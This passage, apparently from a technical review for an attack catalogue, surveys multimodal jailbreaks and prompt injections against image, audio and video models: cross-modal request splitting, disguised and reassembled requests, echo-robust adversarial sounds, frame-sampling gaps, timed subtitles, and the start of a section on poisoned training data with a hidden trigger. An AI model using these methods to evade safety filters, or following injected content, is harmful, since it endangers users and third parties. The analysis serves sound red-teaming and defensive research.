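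Other attacks don't limit how much each pixel can change. Schaeffer and colleagues let every colour value take any of its 256 levels, so their images needn't resemble a photograph. A patch attack restricts the area instead and may change everything inside it. A definition that requires invisibility would exclude both kinds of attack, although they are calculated in the same way as invisible ones. It would also make the classification depend on the viewer's eyesight and screen.

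As with written instructions, whether the change has to be invisible depends on who looks at the picture. For Zhang and colleagues, an attack must make the model do what the attacker wants, and whoever sees the picture must accept it as what it appears to be. That seems a better model for a catalogue entry. The entry could define the perturbation as a change that someone optimised against a model, and have testers record the limit on the change and whether any person would see the image before the model acts on it.

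## Requests divided between text and picture

In a cross-modal attack, the typed text and the picture each look acceptable, and the harmful meaning arises only when the model combines them. For example, the employee might photograph a restaurant receipt and type "How do I make another one of these?" The question would be harmless next to a photo of a cake, and the expense assistant routinely receives photos of receipts, but together they amount to a request for help with forgery.

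| Typed question | With a photo of a cake | With a photo of a receipt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "How do I make another one of these?" | A recipe | Forgery |
| "What did this cost?" | A price | An ordinary claim |

Suppose the company checks the text with one filter and the picture with another. Let $t(q)$ be 1 if the text filter flags the question $q$, and let $v(I)$ be 1 if the image filter flags the picture $I$. The company blocks the message if

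$$t(q) \lor v(I) = 1$$

No choice of $t$ and $v$ blocks only the forgery request. If the text filter flags the question, it also blocks the request for a cake recipe, and if the image filter flags receipts, the assistant becomes useless for ordinary questions about them. More accurate filters of the same kind wouldn't help, because neither receives the combination that makes the request harmful. A single filter that received the question together with a caption such as "a restaurant receipt" could catch it. Attacks vary greatly in how much of the picture a caption would have to convey.

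### A picture in place of a word

The simplest variant replaces a harmful word with a picture of the thing, and the typed question refers to it as "this". An image filter might recognise a plain photo of a forbidden object, so *Jailbreak in pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) uses an encoder attack of the kind described earlier to give a harmless-looking picture nearly the same vectors as a harmful one. The language model then treats the forbidden object as the subject of the question.

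Making one image took 10 to 15 minutes on a single GPU in Google Colab. The team sent 6,400 queries to two open models, and three people judged the answers.

| What the image's vectors imitate | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A harmful word, through the text encoder | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| A picture of the harmful word | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| A picture of the harmful object | 84.9% | 60.8% |
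| A picture with both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

The first row is the most informative. CLIP, the encoder in these tests, gives pictures and words vectors in separate regions. Shayegani and colleagues suspect that an image made to match a word's vector ends up with a vector unlike any real picture's, so the model can't interpret it. They also warn against taking LLaMA-Adapter's lower rates as evidence of safety, since that model understands images poorly. Both models date from 2023, and the main results don't include a rate for the same requests typed out in full.

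One image works with several vague questions and vice versa, so 20 images and 20 questions would give 400 combinations. A test with 400 such prompts may therefore cover only one technique.

An attacker could also use the same kind of image for an indirect injection, in which a user asks for something innocent, such as a cover letter, but the image comes from a third party. In a further 1,350 queries of this kind, the attacker's content appeared in LLaVA's answers 75% to 81% of the time, depending on what the image imitated.

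More recent attacks do not need computed pixels. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes four. One replaces harmful objects in pictures with harmless ones and uses the harmless names in the typed request. Another replaces harmful words on objects such as book covers, leaving the rest of the scene to convey the original meaning. The third uses analogy puzzles whose answer is a forbidden concept, and the fourth writes requests in picture symbols with a legend.

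On Claude Haiku 4.5, the symbol attack succeeded 40.9% of the time, compared with 10.7% for a control that used an equivalent cipher in text. Both versions make the model decode something, so the difference probably comes from the medium. This fits the earlier evidence that refusals learned from text only partly carry over to pictures.

### Requests the model has to reassemble

FigStep displays the forbidden request openly in the picture, and newer models often refuse it. *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes MML, an attack that disguises the request in the picture and uses the typed text to have the model recover it. MML has four basic disguises: swapping harmful words for harmless ones, mirroring the picture, rotating it, and encoding the words in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The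 typed text also sets the task in a fictional story that calls for a villain's answer.

On the 500 questions from the FigStep experiments, the best disguise succeeded 97.8% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 33.0% for FigStep. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded 69.4% of the time, compared with 16.6% for FigStep. The abstract gives 99.4% for GPT-4o, which doesn't match the detailed results. Base64 worked almost as well as the other disguises on GPT-4o (97.2%) but much worse on Claude (22.4%). The team suspects that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically against requests in base64.

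The comparison with FigStep can't show how much the disguise contributes, because MML also adds the story. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) raises a similar objection to HADES, an attack that amplifies harmful content in an image. HADES reportedly raised harmful responses by 20 to 40 percentage points, but it also changes the wording, so the image may not account for the whole rise. A catalogue entry for MML arguably describes two techniques, the disguise and the story, and the story would also work in a text-only message.

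MML doesn't fit the definition of a cross-modal attack perfectly either, because whether each part "looks acceptable" depends on the filter. The typed message includes the words of the original request in scrambled order, as a hint for the decoding. A filter that checks for whole sentences would pass this, but one that checks for suspicious words might not.

In *PHANTOM*, a dataset built with several of these methods, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) describe two more ways to rearrange a request. One is FC-Attack, in which an auxiliary model breaks a harmful task into steps and a program draws them as a flowchart. The target model receives the flowchart with a standard text instruction to reason through the steps. The team used an auxiliary model whose refusals had been removed.

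An attacker who uses FC-Attack already has an outline of the answer in the flowchart. The target model might add dangerous detail or only turn the boxes into sentences, and a success rate doesn't distinguish the two unless the judge compares the answer with the flowchart. The boxes also contain ordinary text, so a filter with character recognition could read the steps without the typed message. FC-Attack is therefore closer to a typographic attack, and Gallivanone and colleagues group it that way.

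CS-DJ is placed in the same group. It splits a request into three less harmful parts, writes each part in its own picture, and adds nine photographs chosen to have the lowest possible CLIP similarity to the request. According to *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, the inventors of CS-DJ argue that this complexity distracts the model's safety processing. Splitting the request could also explain the result, since each part is milder than the whole. Replacing the nine photographs with blank squares would show how much the distraction matters.

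Another attack, VoTA, combines harmless images into a harmful story. A definition that requires two kinds of input would exclude a story told only in pictures. Yet a filter that checks one picture at a time fails on it, just as separate filters fail on the forgery question, because each part looks harmless alone. It seems better to define these attacks by whether the parts are acceptable separately, and to record the media as a detail.

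### Pairs written by another model

*IDEATOR*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, uses a vision-language model to automate the writing of attacks. The model writes a message and a description of a picture, and an image generator produces the picture. After the target responds, the attacking model analyses the response and writes a new message and description. The target receives only the latest message and picture. The team ran seven sequences of three rounds for each harmful goal, which allows up to 21 attempts.

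Against MiniGPT-4, IDEATOR succeeded on 94% of 100 harmful goals, after an average of 5.34 queries. Human reviewers counted only relevant, usable answers as successes. But MiniGPT-4 is an old model, and this version was built on Vicuna, which refuses few requests. It fulfilled 35% of the goals without any attack.

Some of the rise from 35% to 94% may come from repeated tries. If each plain request had an independent 35% chance, five tries would succeed at least once

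$$1 - 0.65^5 \approx 88\%$$

of the time. Real tries aren't independent, but a fair comparison would still allow the plain requests as many of them as the attack.

Reusing the pairs on other models gives better evidence that the pairs themselves matter. They succeeded 82% of the time against a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, up from 7% with no attack. The rate rose from 12% to 88% on InstructBLIP and from 16% to 75% on Meta's Chameleon. All three models are also old. On a benchmark the team built with a stronger attacking model, attacks from the harder part succeeded 46.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 19.7% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

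IDEATOR is hard to classify in a catalogue because it names a way of producing attacks, not a mechanism. One image-text pair it produces might hide the harmful subject in the picture, while another might tell the whole story in text and add a picture for atmosphere. Only the first is strictly cross-modal. A tester who reports using IDEATOR should therefore also classify the pairs it produced.

### The same methods on 2026 models

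Gallivanone and colleagues generated attacks against open models and then sent 1,100 for each method to six commercial models.

| Model | IDEATOR | MML | FC-Attack | CS-DJ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 76% | 61% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 85% | 71% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 56% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% | 3% | 63% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26% | 15% | 67% | 78% |
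| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 43% | 37% | 66% |

IDEATOR's rates on the commercial models are far below the 94% on MiniGPT-4, though the conditions differ. The method's main idea is to adapt to a model's answers, which the stored pairs couldn't do, so a live attacker might do better.

MML's success rate fell from 56% on Claude Opus 4.6 to 3% on Opus 4.7, while CS-DJ's barely changed and IDEATOR's rose, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer against every attack in a catalogue. Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 against MML's kind of disguise. A filter that recognises MML's typed instructions would have a similar effect, because every MML sample in the dataset follows the same template.

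CS-DJ may need a capable target model. It succeeded only 6% of the time against LLaVA 1.6, an older open model that probably struggles to piece together twelve pictures. But MML succeeded 75% of the time against the same model, which complicates this explanation because MML also requires the model to decode a disguised request. Perhaps the scrambled words in MML's typed hint were enough for the model to work out the request.

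The absolute rates are less reliable than the ranking. An automated judge scored every answer, with no manual checks. Gallivanone and colleagues say that harmful content often appeared inside longer, mostly benign answers, and they treat the rates as relative to this judge. The table also has no column for the same requests without an attack. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, MML's average of 43% combines 1% for criminal and economic requests with 94% for a category that includes medical, legal and financial advice. A model might well answer many questions of that kind without an attack.

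### Requests that depend on a drawing

In all the attacks above, someone could write the full request as a sentence. In *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) study requests that they argue cannot be written this way. A harmless equivalent would be asking "How do I put this together?" about the exploded drawing that comes with a bookcase. A caption could say that the drawing shows a bookcase with fourteen parts, but nobody could assemble the bookcase from that caption.

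They call the property visual exclusivity and define it by three conditions. Let $q'$ be any paraphrase of the typed question and $D_L(I)$ a description of the image of at most $L$ tokens, with $L$ set to 512. Let $J$ be 1 if an answer achieves the harmful goal and 0 otherwise. Then, on average,

$$J(M_{\text{text}}(q')) \approx 0, \qquad J(M_{\text{mm}}(I, q)) \gg 0, \qquad J(M_{\text{text}}(q' \oplus D_L(I))) \approx 0$$

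where $M_{\text{text}}$ is a text-only model, $M_{\text{mm}}$ a multimodal one, and $\oplus$ joins the question and the description. In words, the question fails without the image, it can succeed with the image, and a detailed description can't replace the image. A drawing with labels still qualifies if the answer depends on how the parts relate to each other and not just on the labels.

The team collected 440 questions in 15 categories of harm, each paired with a real image such as a circuit diagram, floor plan or chemical formula. To check the conditions, they used Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the text-only model, with ten paraphrases per question. Without the image, none of the 440 questions produced a harmful answer, and neither did descriptions written by the same model. Three people then checked 100 random items and all agreed that 96 met the definition.

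The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem because Claude refuses most harmful requests, so a failure doesn't show whether it lacked the information or declined to use it. With the image attached, the plain question succeeded only 8.4% of the time on the same model, so the success rates with and without the picture differ little. A text-only model that never refuses would make a better test. Claude might also have left dangerous details out of the descriptions it wrote.

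The 512-token limit also matters. A circuit diagram is largely a list of which part connects to which. If each connection took six tokens, a circuit with 60 connections would need 360, which is within the limit. A floor plan with exact distances would take more, but in principle a long enough text can describe any drawing. "No short text version" would therefore be more accurate than "no text version". It is also the more relevant description for a filter, since most captions are much shorter than 512 tokens.

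Zhang, Ge and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to exploit these requests by planning a whole conversation in advance. Their system, MM-Plan, gives the user an innocent role, spreads the request over up to ten turns, and can crop, mask or blur parts of the picture. They tested it on 320 of the items.

| Model | Plain question with the picture | Best earlier attack | MM-Plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
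| Llama 3.2 11B | 13.4% | 25.6% | 64.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.2% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9% | 33.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 14.4% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.6% | 3.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.7% | 15.0% | 27.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 24.4% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.7% | 15.9% | 43.8% |

The judge was again Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which agreed with a human panel on 92% of safety verdicts and 89% of verdicts about usable harm. An answer counted as a success only if it gave specific instructions that drew on the picture. This rule is stricter than most, but if it also applied to the tests without an image, almost no answer there could have counted.

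The last column reflects more than visual exclusivity. By default, MM-Plan presents its final question as text in an image, as FigStep does. Without that step, its success rate on Claude 4.5 Sonnet drops from 46.3% to 41.3%. Turning off cropping, masking and blurring lowers the rate by 27.5 points, so most of MM-Plan's success on this model depends on manipulating the picture.

A filter test by Zhang, Ge and colleagues suggests that standard defences fail when an attack spreads a request over several turns, each of which looks harmless. They instead argue that the reliance on a drawing makes these defences largely ineffective. In the test, they placed Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier that takes both text and images, in front of Qwen3-VL-8B. The filter could evidently deal with the drawings, since it cut the success rate of the plain question with a picture from 11.9% to 0.3%, but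 it cut MM-Plan's success rate only from 54.4% to 49.4%. As in the forgery question, MM-Plan divides the request between text and picture, but it also divides it over several turns.

### Where a question becomes an attack

The rates for the plain question with a picture come from undisguised requests, in which a user attached a drawing and asked about it, as the employee did with the receipt. It is hard to tell from the input whether such a request is an attack. A locksmith and a burglar could send the same photo of a lock with the same words, and whether the message counts as a jailbreak depends on the sender's purpose, which isn't part of the model's input.

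HarmBench, an older set of safety tests, has the same problem. Of its 110 multimodal items, 50 concern CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Asking a model to read one may break the model's rules, but the request doesn't seem to involve an attack technique. Zhang, Ge and colleagues left these items out when they used HarmBench because they considered reading characters different from the dangerous reasoning they wanted to test.

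A workable rule is to compare each input with a baseline, the plainest way of asking for the same thing. If the sender changed the request to make the model more likely to comply, that change is the attack. FigStep turns a typed question into a picture, and MML disguises the picture. MM-Plan adds a false role and a long conversation. If the user needs a drawing to ask the question, the baseline is the plain question with its drawing. On Claude 4.5 Sonnet, MM-Plan raised the success rate by 38 points over that baseline.

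The rule's weakness is that it can classify identical messages differently. A message would be an attack if the sender could have described the object in a sentence but chose a drawing because models refuse less often when the harm is in a picture, but not if the sender had only the drawing. A tester can tell these cases apart in her own test because she knows whether a typed version exists, but a company examining its users' messages can't.

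Plain questions with pictures are still worth listing in catalogues. In tests by Li and colleagues, models often failed to refuse harmful pictures that came with plain questions, and such failures can be as serious as those from elaborate attacks. Testers use catalogues for ideas, and one who works only from typed requests would never find these failures.

When two different measurements share a name, the combined success rate depends on the proportion of each, as it does when a test counts jailbreaks and injections together. A team could also claim to have covered an attack type when it had only asked harmful questions. A developer who treats every technical drawing as a sign of attack would refuse legitimate requests from electricians and nurses.

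A catalogue could include both kinds of request and the things attackers do to them, and label each entry accordingly. An entry such as visual exclusivity would describe a kind of request and the harm it could cause, while the entries for disguises, false roles and cropped pictures would describe what an attacker does to a request. For each attack, testers would report the success rates of the unaltered request and of the request under attack. If a request depends on a drawing, the unaltered version has to include it, because the text alone gives the model nothing to refuse.

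## Attacks through speech, other sound and video

Suppose the expense assistant also accepts voice messages, and the employee dictates her claim while music plays from the restaurant's loudspeakers. Her phone records both, so the owner can use the loudspeakers to add sound to her message without touching the phone or the receipt. The effect depends on how the assistant processes the recording.

### Transcribing speech or taking it in directly

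*AudioJailbreak* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cascaded models, which transcribe speech for a text-only language model, from end-to-end models, which process the sound directly. Most end-to-end models have an encoder that computes vectors from the recording, as a vision encoder does from a photo. Others cut the recording into short segments and replace each with a token from a fixed set, so the language model receives sound in the same form as words.

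Text attacks also work on cascaded models if they can be spoken aloud. Chen and colleagues applied five known text jailbreaks to 50 harmful requests and converted the results to speech with a synthesiser. Jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences still worked on a cascaded model, but one that adds a computed string of odd characters failed. The synthesiser can't pronounce many of those characters, and the recogniser doesn't transcribe non-words.

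On end-to-end models, the spoken jailbreaks succeeded 9.1% of the time on average, compared with 42.7% for the typed versions. This is poor evidence that end-to-end models are safer. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the drop to length, because some encoders accept at most 30 seconds of sound and many text jailbreaks take longer than that to read aloud. Models that accept longer recordings would not have this accidental protection.

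### Spoken instructions

The simplest audio attack is a clearly spoken request or command. The employee could attempt her jailbreak this way, and the owner could play his injection as an announcement.

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 audio models on 246 harmful requests, both typed and read out by a synthetic voice. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success. When people checked 180 of these verdicts, they disagreed with three. On average, the models complied with 17.0% of typed requests and 21.5% of spoken ones, but the results varied widely.

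| Model | Typed | Spoken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6% | 58.9% |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| Spirit LM | 56.1% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.1% | 5.7% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that models which turn sound into tokens keep more of the safety they have with text. The evidence is thin. Their main example is GLM-4-Voice, with 18.7% for typed requests and 19.5% for spoken ones, but elsewhere they give 26.4% for what appear to be the same spoken requests. Qwen2-Audio, which turns sound into vectors rather than tokens, has an equally small gap between typed and spoken requests.

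Some text jailbreaks work when read aloud. One rewords each request in 40 persuasive ways, and it succeeded on 90.4% of requests as speech and 86.3% as text. A request counted as a success if any of its 40 versions worked, so if the versions succeeded independently, a success rate of about 6% per version would be enough to reach 90.4%.

The benchmark's best-known figure is 96.2% for an attack called AdvWave. In the version behind this figure, GPT-4o rewrites the request for up to 30 rounds and a synthetic voice reads it out. This makes it a text attack delivered as speech, although the name suggests a change to the sound wave. GPT-4o also judged the answers during the rewriting, using the same scoring prompt as the final evaluation, so the rewriting partly tuned the attack to its final judge.

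### Altered delivery

Altered delivery keeps the words and changes how they sound. Peng and colleagues reused the editing tools of *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025), which change the pitch, speed, emphasis, intonation or accent, or add noise. A shift of $\Delta p$ semitones multiplies every frequency by

$$2^{\Delta p/12}$$

so the largest shift in the test, eight semitones, raises the voice by a factor of about 1.6. Each request had 18 edited versions. Another attack combined such edits at random to make 600.

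| Model | Plain speech | 18 edited versions | 600 edited versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpeechGPT | 20.7% | 69.5% | 81.3% |
| Spirit LM | 27.2% | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 26.4% | 61.0% | 89.0% |
| SALMONN | 38.6% | 92.3% | 98.8% |

These rates seem to be the share of requests for which at least one version worked, and the number of tries probably explains much of the increase. The models always output their most likely next token, so resending the same recording would have produced the same answer. A small edit gives the attacker another try, whether or not the model responds systematically to pitch or speed.

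The results for single changes support this reading. The average success rate was 22.1% to 24.5% with British, Indian and Australian accents, 22.1% with an American accent, and 21.5% with recordings of six real people. Accents changed the rates for individual models, but not in a consistent direction. Spirit LM's rate rose from 27% to about 40% with each of the three non-American accents, while SALMONN's fell from 39% to 19% with a British accent.

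Changing the language had a larger effect than changing the voice, and it lowered the attack success rate. Derner and Batistič found the opposite for requests shown as images in smaller languages. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models had too little training in other languages, which would make them worse at answering any request. Peng and colleagues also did little testing of emotional tone, which a transcript loses more completely than any other part of delivery.

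### Several sounds at once

A microphone adds all the sounds in a room into one waveform, and an attacker can use this to put harmful material next to ordinary speech. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, built a benchmark, SACRED-Bench, from three such mixtures:

- Overlapping speech (400 recordings) joins a harmful utterance to an innocent one that gives a pretext for it. The harmful part is faster and quieter.
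- Background sound (1,364 recordings) puts ordinary speech over sounds from adult, violent or criminal videos.
- Dialogue (717 recordings) turns a harmful request into a conversation between two synthetic voices. A typed question then asks about "the device mentioned in the discussion", for instance.

For the overlaps and background sounds, the model has to answer whether the recording is harmless, for example whether it is suitable for a five-year-old, and the attack succeeds if the model answers yes. For the dialogues, Gemini 2.5 Pro judges the answers. The last column of the table shows how often each model flagged recordings in a set of 400 harmless ones.

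| Model | Overlapping speech | Background sound | Dialogue | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 88.6% | 63.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 99.6% | 53.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 49.3% | 93.2% | 84.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 1.3% |

The abstract gives an overall rate of 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but weighting the three separate rates by the number of recordings gives 73%, so the separate rates are safer to quote.

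The overlap and background columns measure whether the model fails to object to harmful content, which differs from a jailbreak because the model writes nothing harmful itself. Qwen2-Audio's figures are consistent with a model that approves nearly everything. Gemini may not have recognised the background sounds, although two human listeners noticed the harmful content in 96% of a small sample. Such failures matter most in applications that screen recordings for people.

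The name "overlapping speech" is also misleading, because the two voices seem to speak mostly one after the other. When Yang and colleagues varied the settings, the voices overlapped for only 300 to 700 milliseconds. Speeding up the harmful part from 1.3 to 1.5 times normal speed raised Gemini's failure rate from 47% to 61%. Changing the volume or the length of the overlap moved the rate by at most six points, which is within the noise for 100 recordings.

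Like the employee's question about making another receipt, the dialogues are cross-modal attacks, but they use a conversation instead of a photo. On Gemini 1.5 Pro they succeeded 78.6% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the plain typed request and 65.0% for the spoken one. However, misunderstandings also counted as successes, and they account for about 9 percentage points of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 64% success rate. Some dialogues also contain the answer. In an example about fake shop reviews, the second speaker explains the method and the models mostly repeat it, which is similar to how FC-Attack uses flowcharts.

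Another cross-modal attack, from JALMBench, leaves a gap in the typed request where a harmful word belongs and uses a voice to spell out the word letter by letter. It succeeded 81.3% of the time against SALMONN and 72.0% against Qwen2-Audio, but at most 5.7% against the three models that turn sound into tokens. Those three models may simply be bad at assembling spelled words. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the attack succeeded 13.4% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

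Yang and colleagues also trained a filter, SALMONN-Guard, that processes the sound and the typed text together. It let through 12.9% of the overlaps, 5.2% of the background sounds and 14.1% of the dialogues, and flagged none of the harmless recordings. Its training data contained the same three kinds of mixture, but with different requests. It let through 0% of one audio attack and 3% of another, neither of which was in its training data, so it seems to generalise beyond those mixtures.

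### Computed changes to the waveform

A digital recording is a sequence of numbers (samples), and a white-box attacker can adjust them with the same calculation used for pixels. In JALMBench, AdvWave's attack on the waveform raised the success rate from 7.3% to 82.9% on Qwen2-Audio and from 20.7% to 72.4% on SpeechGPT.

The loudness limit is the counterpart of the limit on pixel changes. If samples range from −1 to 1 and no change may exceed $\varepsilon$, the change stays at least

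$$-20\log_{10}\varepsilon \text{ decibels}$$

below the loudest sound that the file can hold. Chen and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.02$ for a change meant to work with many spoken requests, which gives 34 decibels. Whether anyone hears it depends on what else is playing. Loud speech can cover a faint hiss that would be obvious in a pause.

Chen and colleagues set this limit to keep the spoken request intact, not to hide the change. For attacks on a single recording they allowed $\varepsilon = 1$, which barely limits the change. They argue that a victim may not mind a strange sound if its purpose is unclear. They therefore build the attack into music, birdsong or unrelated speech, or play a spoken instruction at double speed.

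In their most realistic scenario, the attacker doesn't know what the user will say, so his sound has to follow any request. He looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{KM}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}\left(x_i \,\Vert\, (x^0+\delta)\otimes r_j\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is likely to begin with the attacker's chosen words. The $x_i$ are $K$ sample requests, $\Vert$ means "followed by", $x^0$ is the music or other carrier, and $\otimes\, r_j$ adds the echo of one of $M$ simulated rooms. The calculation also varies the pause before the attacker's sound by up to a tenth of a second.

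Echo is the main obstacle when such a sound is played through air. The microphone picks up the direct sound and then copies of it reflected from walls and furniture. A reflection that travels 3.4 metres further arrives about 10 milliseconds late, which is 160 samples at 16,000 samples per second, so the carefully chosen samples mix with delayed copies of themselves. Making the change louder also makes the copies louder, and Chen and colleagues found that it didn't help much. Including many simulated rooms in the calculation was more effective. They report 88% success through air when the user is the attacker and 70% when the user is the victim.

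The success rates for these two cases measure different things. When the user was the attacker, a classifier checked the model's answers to 50 harmful requests. When the user was the victim, the team used 50 everyday questions and counted the attack as successful if the model opened with a particular rude refusal. Getting that refusal is much easier than getting a useful harmful answer, which may explain why success rates were close to 100% on all eight open models when the sound was made for one known question. Sounds made to work across questions succeeded at least 76% of the time. Against GPT-4o-Audio, whose weights the team didn't have, the rate was 13% to 34%.

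Making an assistant insult its user, as *AudioJailbreak* does, is a prompt injection by the definitions used here, despite the paper's title. *AudioJailbreak* is a different paper from *Audio Jailbreak* (2025), which introduces a benchmark called AJailBench.

### What time adds to a picture

A video model usually receives a selection of frames. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a two-minute video with 3,600 frames, of which the model receives 16, one every eight seconds. A four-second harmful clip can fit between two of them, and the model then has no trace of something every viewer saw. If the clip lasts $t$ seconds and the gap is $s$, a clip placed at random reaches the model with probability

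$$\min(1,\ t/s)$$

which here is one half. An attacker who knows which frames the service selects can do better than chance. He could also do the reverse and put an instruction only in selected frames, each of which a viewer would see for a thirtieth of a second. This is the resizing attack again, with frames dropped instead of pixels.

Sampling also restricts attacks that spread a message over time. A video could show one harmless word after another, so that a filter checking single frames finds nothing. In the example above, the attacker has to leave each word on screen for eight seconds to be sure it reaches the model, so the video has room for only about 15 words.

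*Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* also describes placing a harmful clip in a corner of every frame or blending it transparently over the whole picture. Giving the model more frames wouldn't help, because the clip is already in each one. The model may overlook the harmful material, as with the background sounds in SACRED-Bench.

For attacks that do draw harmful answers, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video-SafetyBench*, generated 1,132 ten-second videos and paired each with two typed questions. One question states the harmful purpose openly. The other replaces the harmful words with a phrase such as "the device shown in the video". The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, rates each answer from 1 to 5, but the benchmark uses the probabilities $p(k)$ that it gives to the five ratings:

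$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\, p(k)$$

If the judge gives equal weight to 2 and 4, the score is 3. A score above 2.85 counts as a success. This threshold was chosen to match human verdicts and agreed with them 91% of the time.

| Model | Harm stated in the question | Harm only in the video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.9% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 22.4% | 61.9% |
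| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| Average of 24 models | 39.1% | 67.2% |

This matches the pattern for pictures, where harmful words trigger refusals more reliably than harmful images. One category also accounts for much of the lowest rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 58.3% of the openly worded questions that sought specialised advice, and these account for about 5 of its 7.9 percentage points.

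How much video adds to a still image is less clear. Liu and colleagues report an average rise of 8.6 points over static images. When the harm was only in the video, attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-72B succeeded for 66.9% of questions with a single frame and 77.2% with 64 frames. Most of the successful attacks therefore did not need movement. Even the increase of about ten points might come from the number of frames rather than what happens in them. Repeating one frame 64 times, or shuffling the frames, would help separate these explanations.

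*TempJail* (2026) offers better evidence that timing matters. The attack writes the request as a dialogue in subtitles, then optimises when each line appears and how long it stays on screen. Its success rate was higher than that of the strongest earlier video attack by 53 percentage points on GPT-5 and 18 points on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The dialogue form may account for part of the gain, since the earlier attacks used other wording, but in the underlying analysis success depended on duration and timing as well as on meaning.

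A soundtrack can also contradict the picture. A video could show a receipt for €20 while a voice reads out €200, and the assistant would have to record one or the other. This conflict arises only for models that receive both the audio and the images. Video-SafetyBench uses typed questions and SACRED-Bench has no pictures, so neither measures it.

### Which attacks need their own entries

Many of these attacks are already known from images. One way to check whether a particular attack is among them is to remove what the new medium adds, by transcribing the recording or reducing the video to a single frame, and see whether the attack still works. Even if it doesn't, an image attack may use the same mechanism.

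| Attack | Closest image attack | Need for a separate entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken instruction | Readable text in an image | None; record the medium |
| Altered delivery | The same text in another size or colour | None; record the edit and the number of tries |
| Harmful background sound | Harmful picture with a neutral question | None |
| Dialogue with a typed question | Picture that a typed question refers to | None |
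| Computed waveform | Adversarial perturbation | None; record the loudness limit and whether it plays through air |
| Overlapping voices | Transparent overlay | Probably |
| Content placed around sampled frames | Picture that changes when it shrinks | A sub-entry for time |
| Timed subtitles | None | Yes |
| Soundtrack against picture | Misleading label on an object | Unclear without tests |

Timed subtitles have the strongest case for a separate entry, because a still image has no duration or order to optimise. Overlapping voices are harder to decide. Two sentences in a picture normally occupy different places, so a filter can crop each one separately, but simultaneous voices occupy the same audio samples, and a speech recogniser may transcribe only the louder one. That difference seems large enough to justify an entry, though recordings in which the voices overlap for only half a second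 barely test it.

The owner's loudspeaker matters more for the access it gives him than for how the attack works. Like a printed sign, it lets him reach the model through the physical scene, but he can also wait for the employee to finish speaking and then add words to the end of her message. A catalogue could record this kind of access for any attack played through air, whether the sound is a plain announcement or a computed hiss.

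The name of AATMF's entry "Video Manipulation Attacks" would apply to a clip hidden between frames, a harmful moving picture, and timed subtitles. A tester who had tried only the moving picture could report the entry as covered, although most of that attack works on a single frame.

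## Training data and hidden triggers

The attacks described so far target models that have already been trained. An attacker can also act earlier, while the developer is still collecting training data. In data poisoning, the attacker alters some of the training examples or adds new ones so that the model learns something the developer didn't intend. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until a particular signal, called the trigger, appears in its input, and then does what the attacker wants.

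Data poisoning and backdoors overlap but aren't the same. Poisoned data is a common way to create a backdoor, but the MITRE ATLAS entry *Poison AI Model* also covers attackers who change a model's weights directly. Poisoned data can also change what a model says about a whole subject without anyone adding a trigger later.

### From planted examples to a later photo

Suppose the company fine-tunes its expense assistant, meaning it trains the finished model further, on a public collection of 20,000 receipt photos with questions and correct answers. The restaurant owner has contributed 200 more examples. Each contains a photo of a genuine receipt with a small blue star in one corner, a question about whether to approve the claim, and the answer "Approved, no checks needed". MITRE ATLAS lists this method as *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, which covers both new datasets and altered copies of existing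 ones.

Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = -\sum_{\text{clean}} \log P_\Theta(y \mid q, I) \;-\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \log P_\Theta(y_b \mid q, I_\tau)$$

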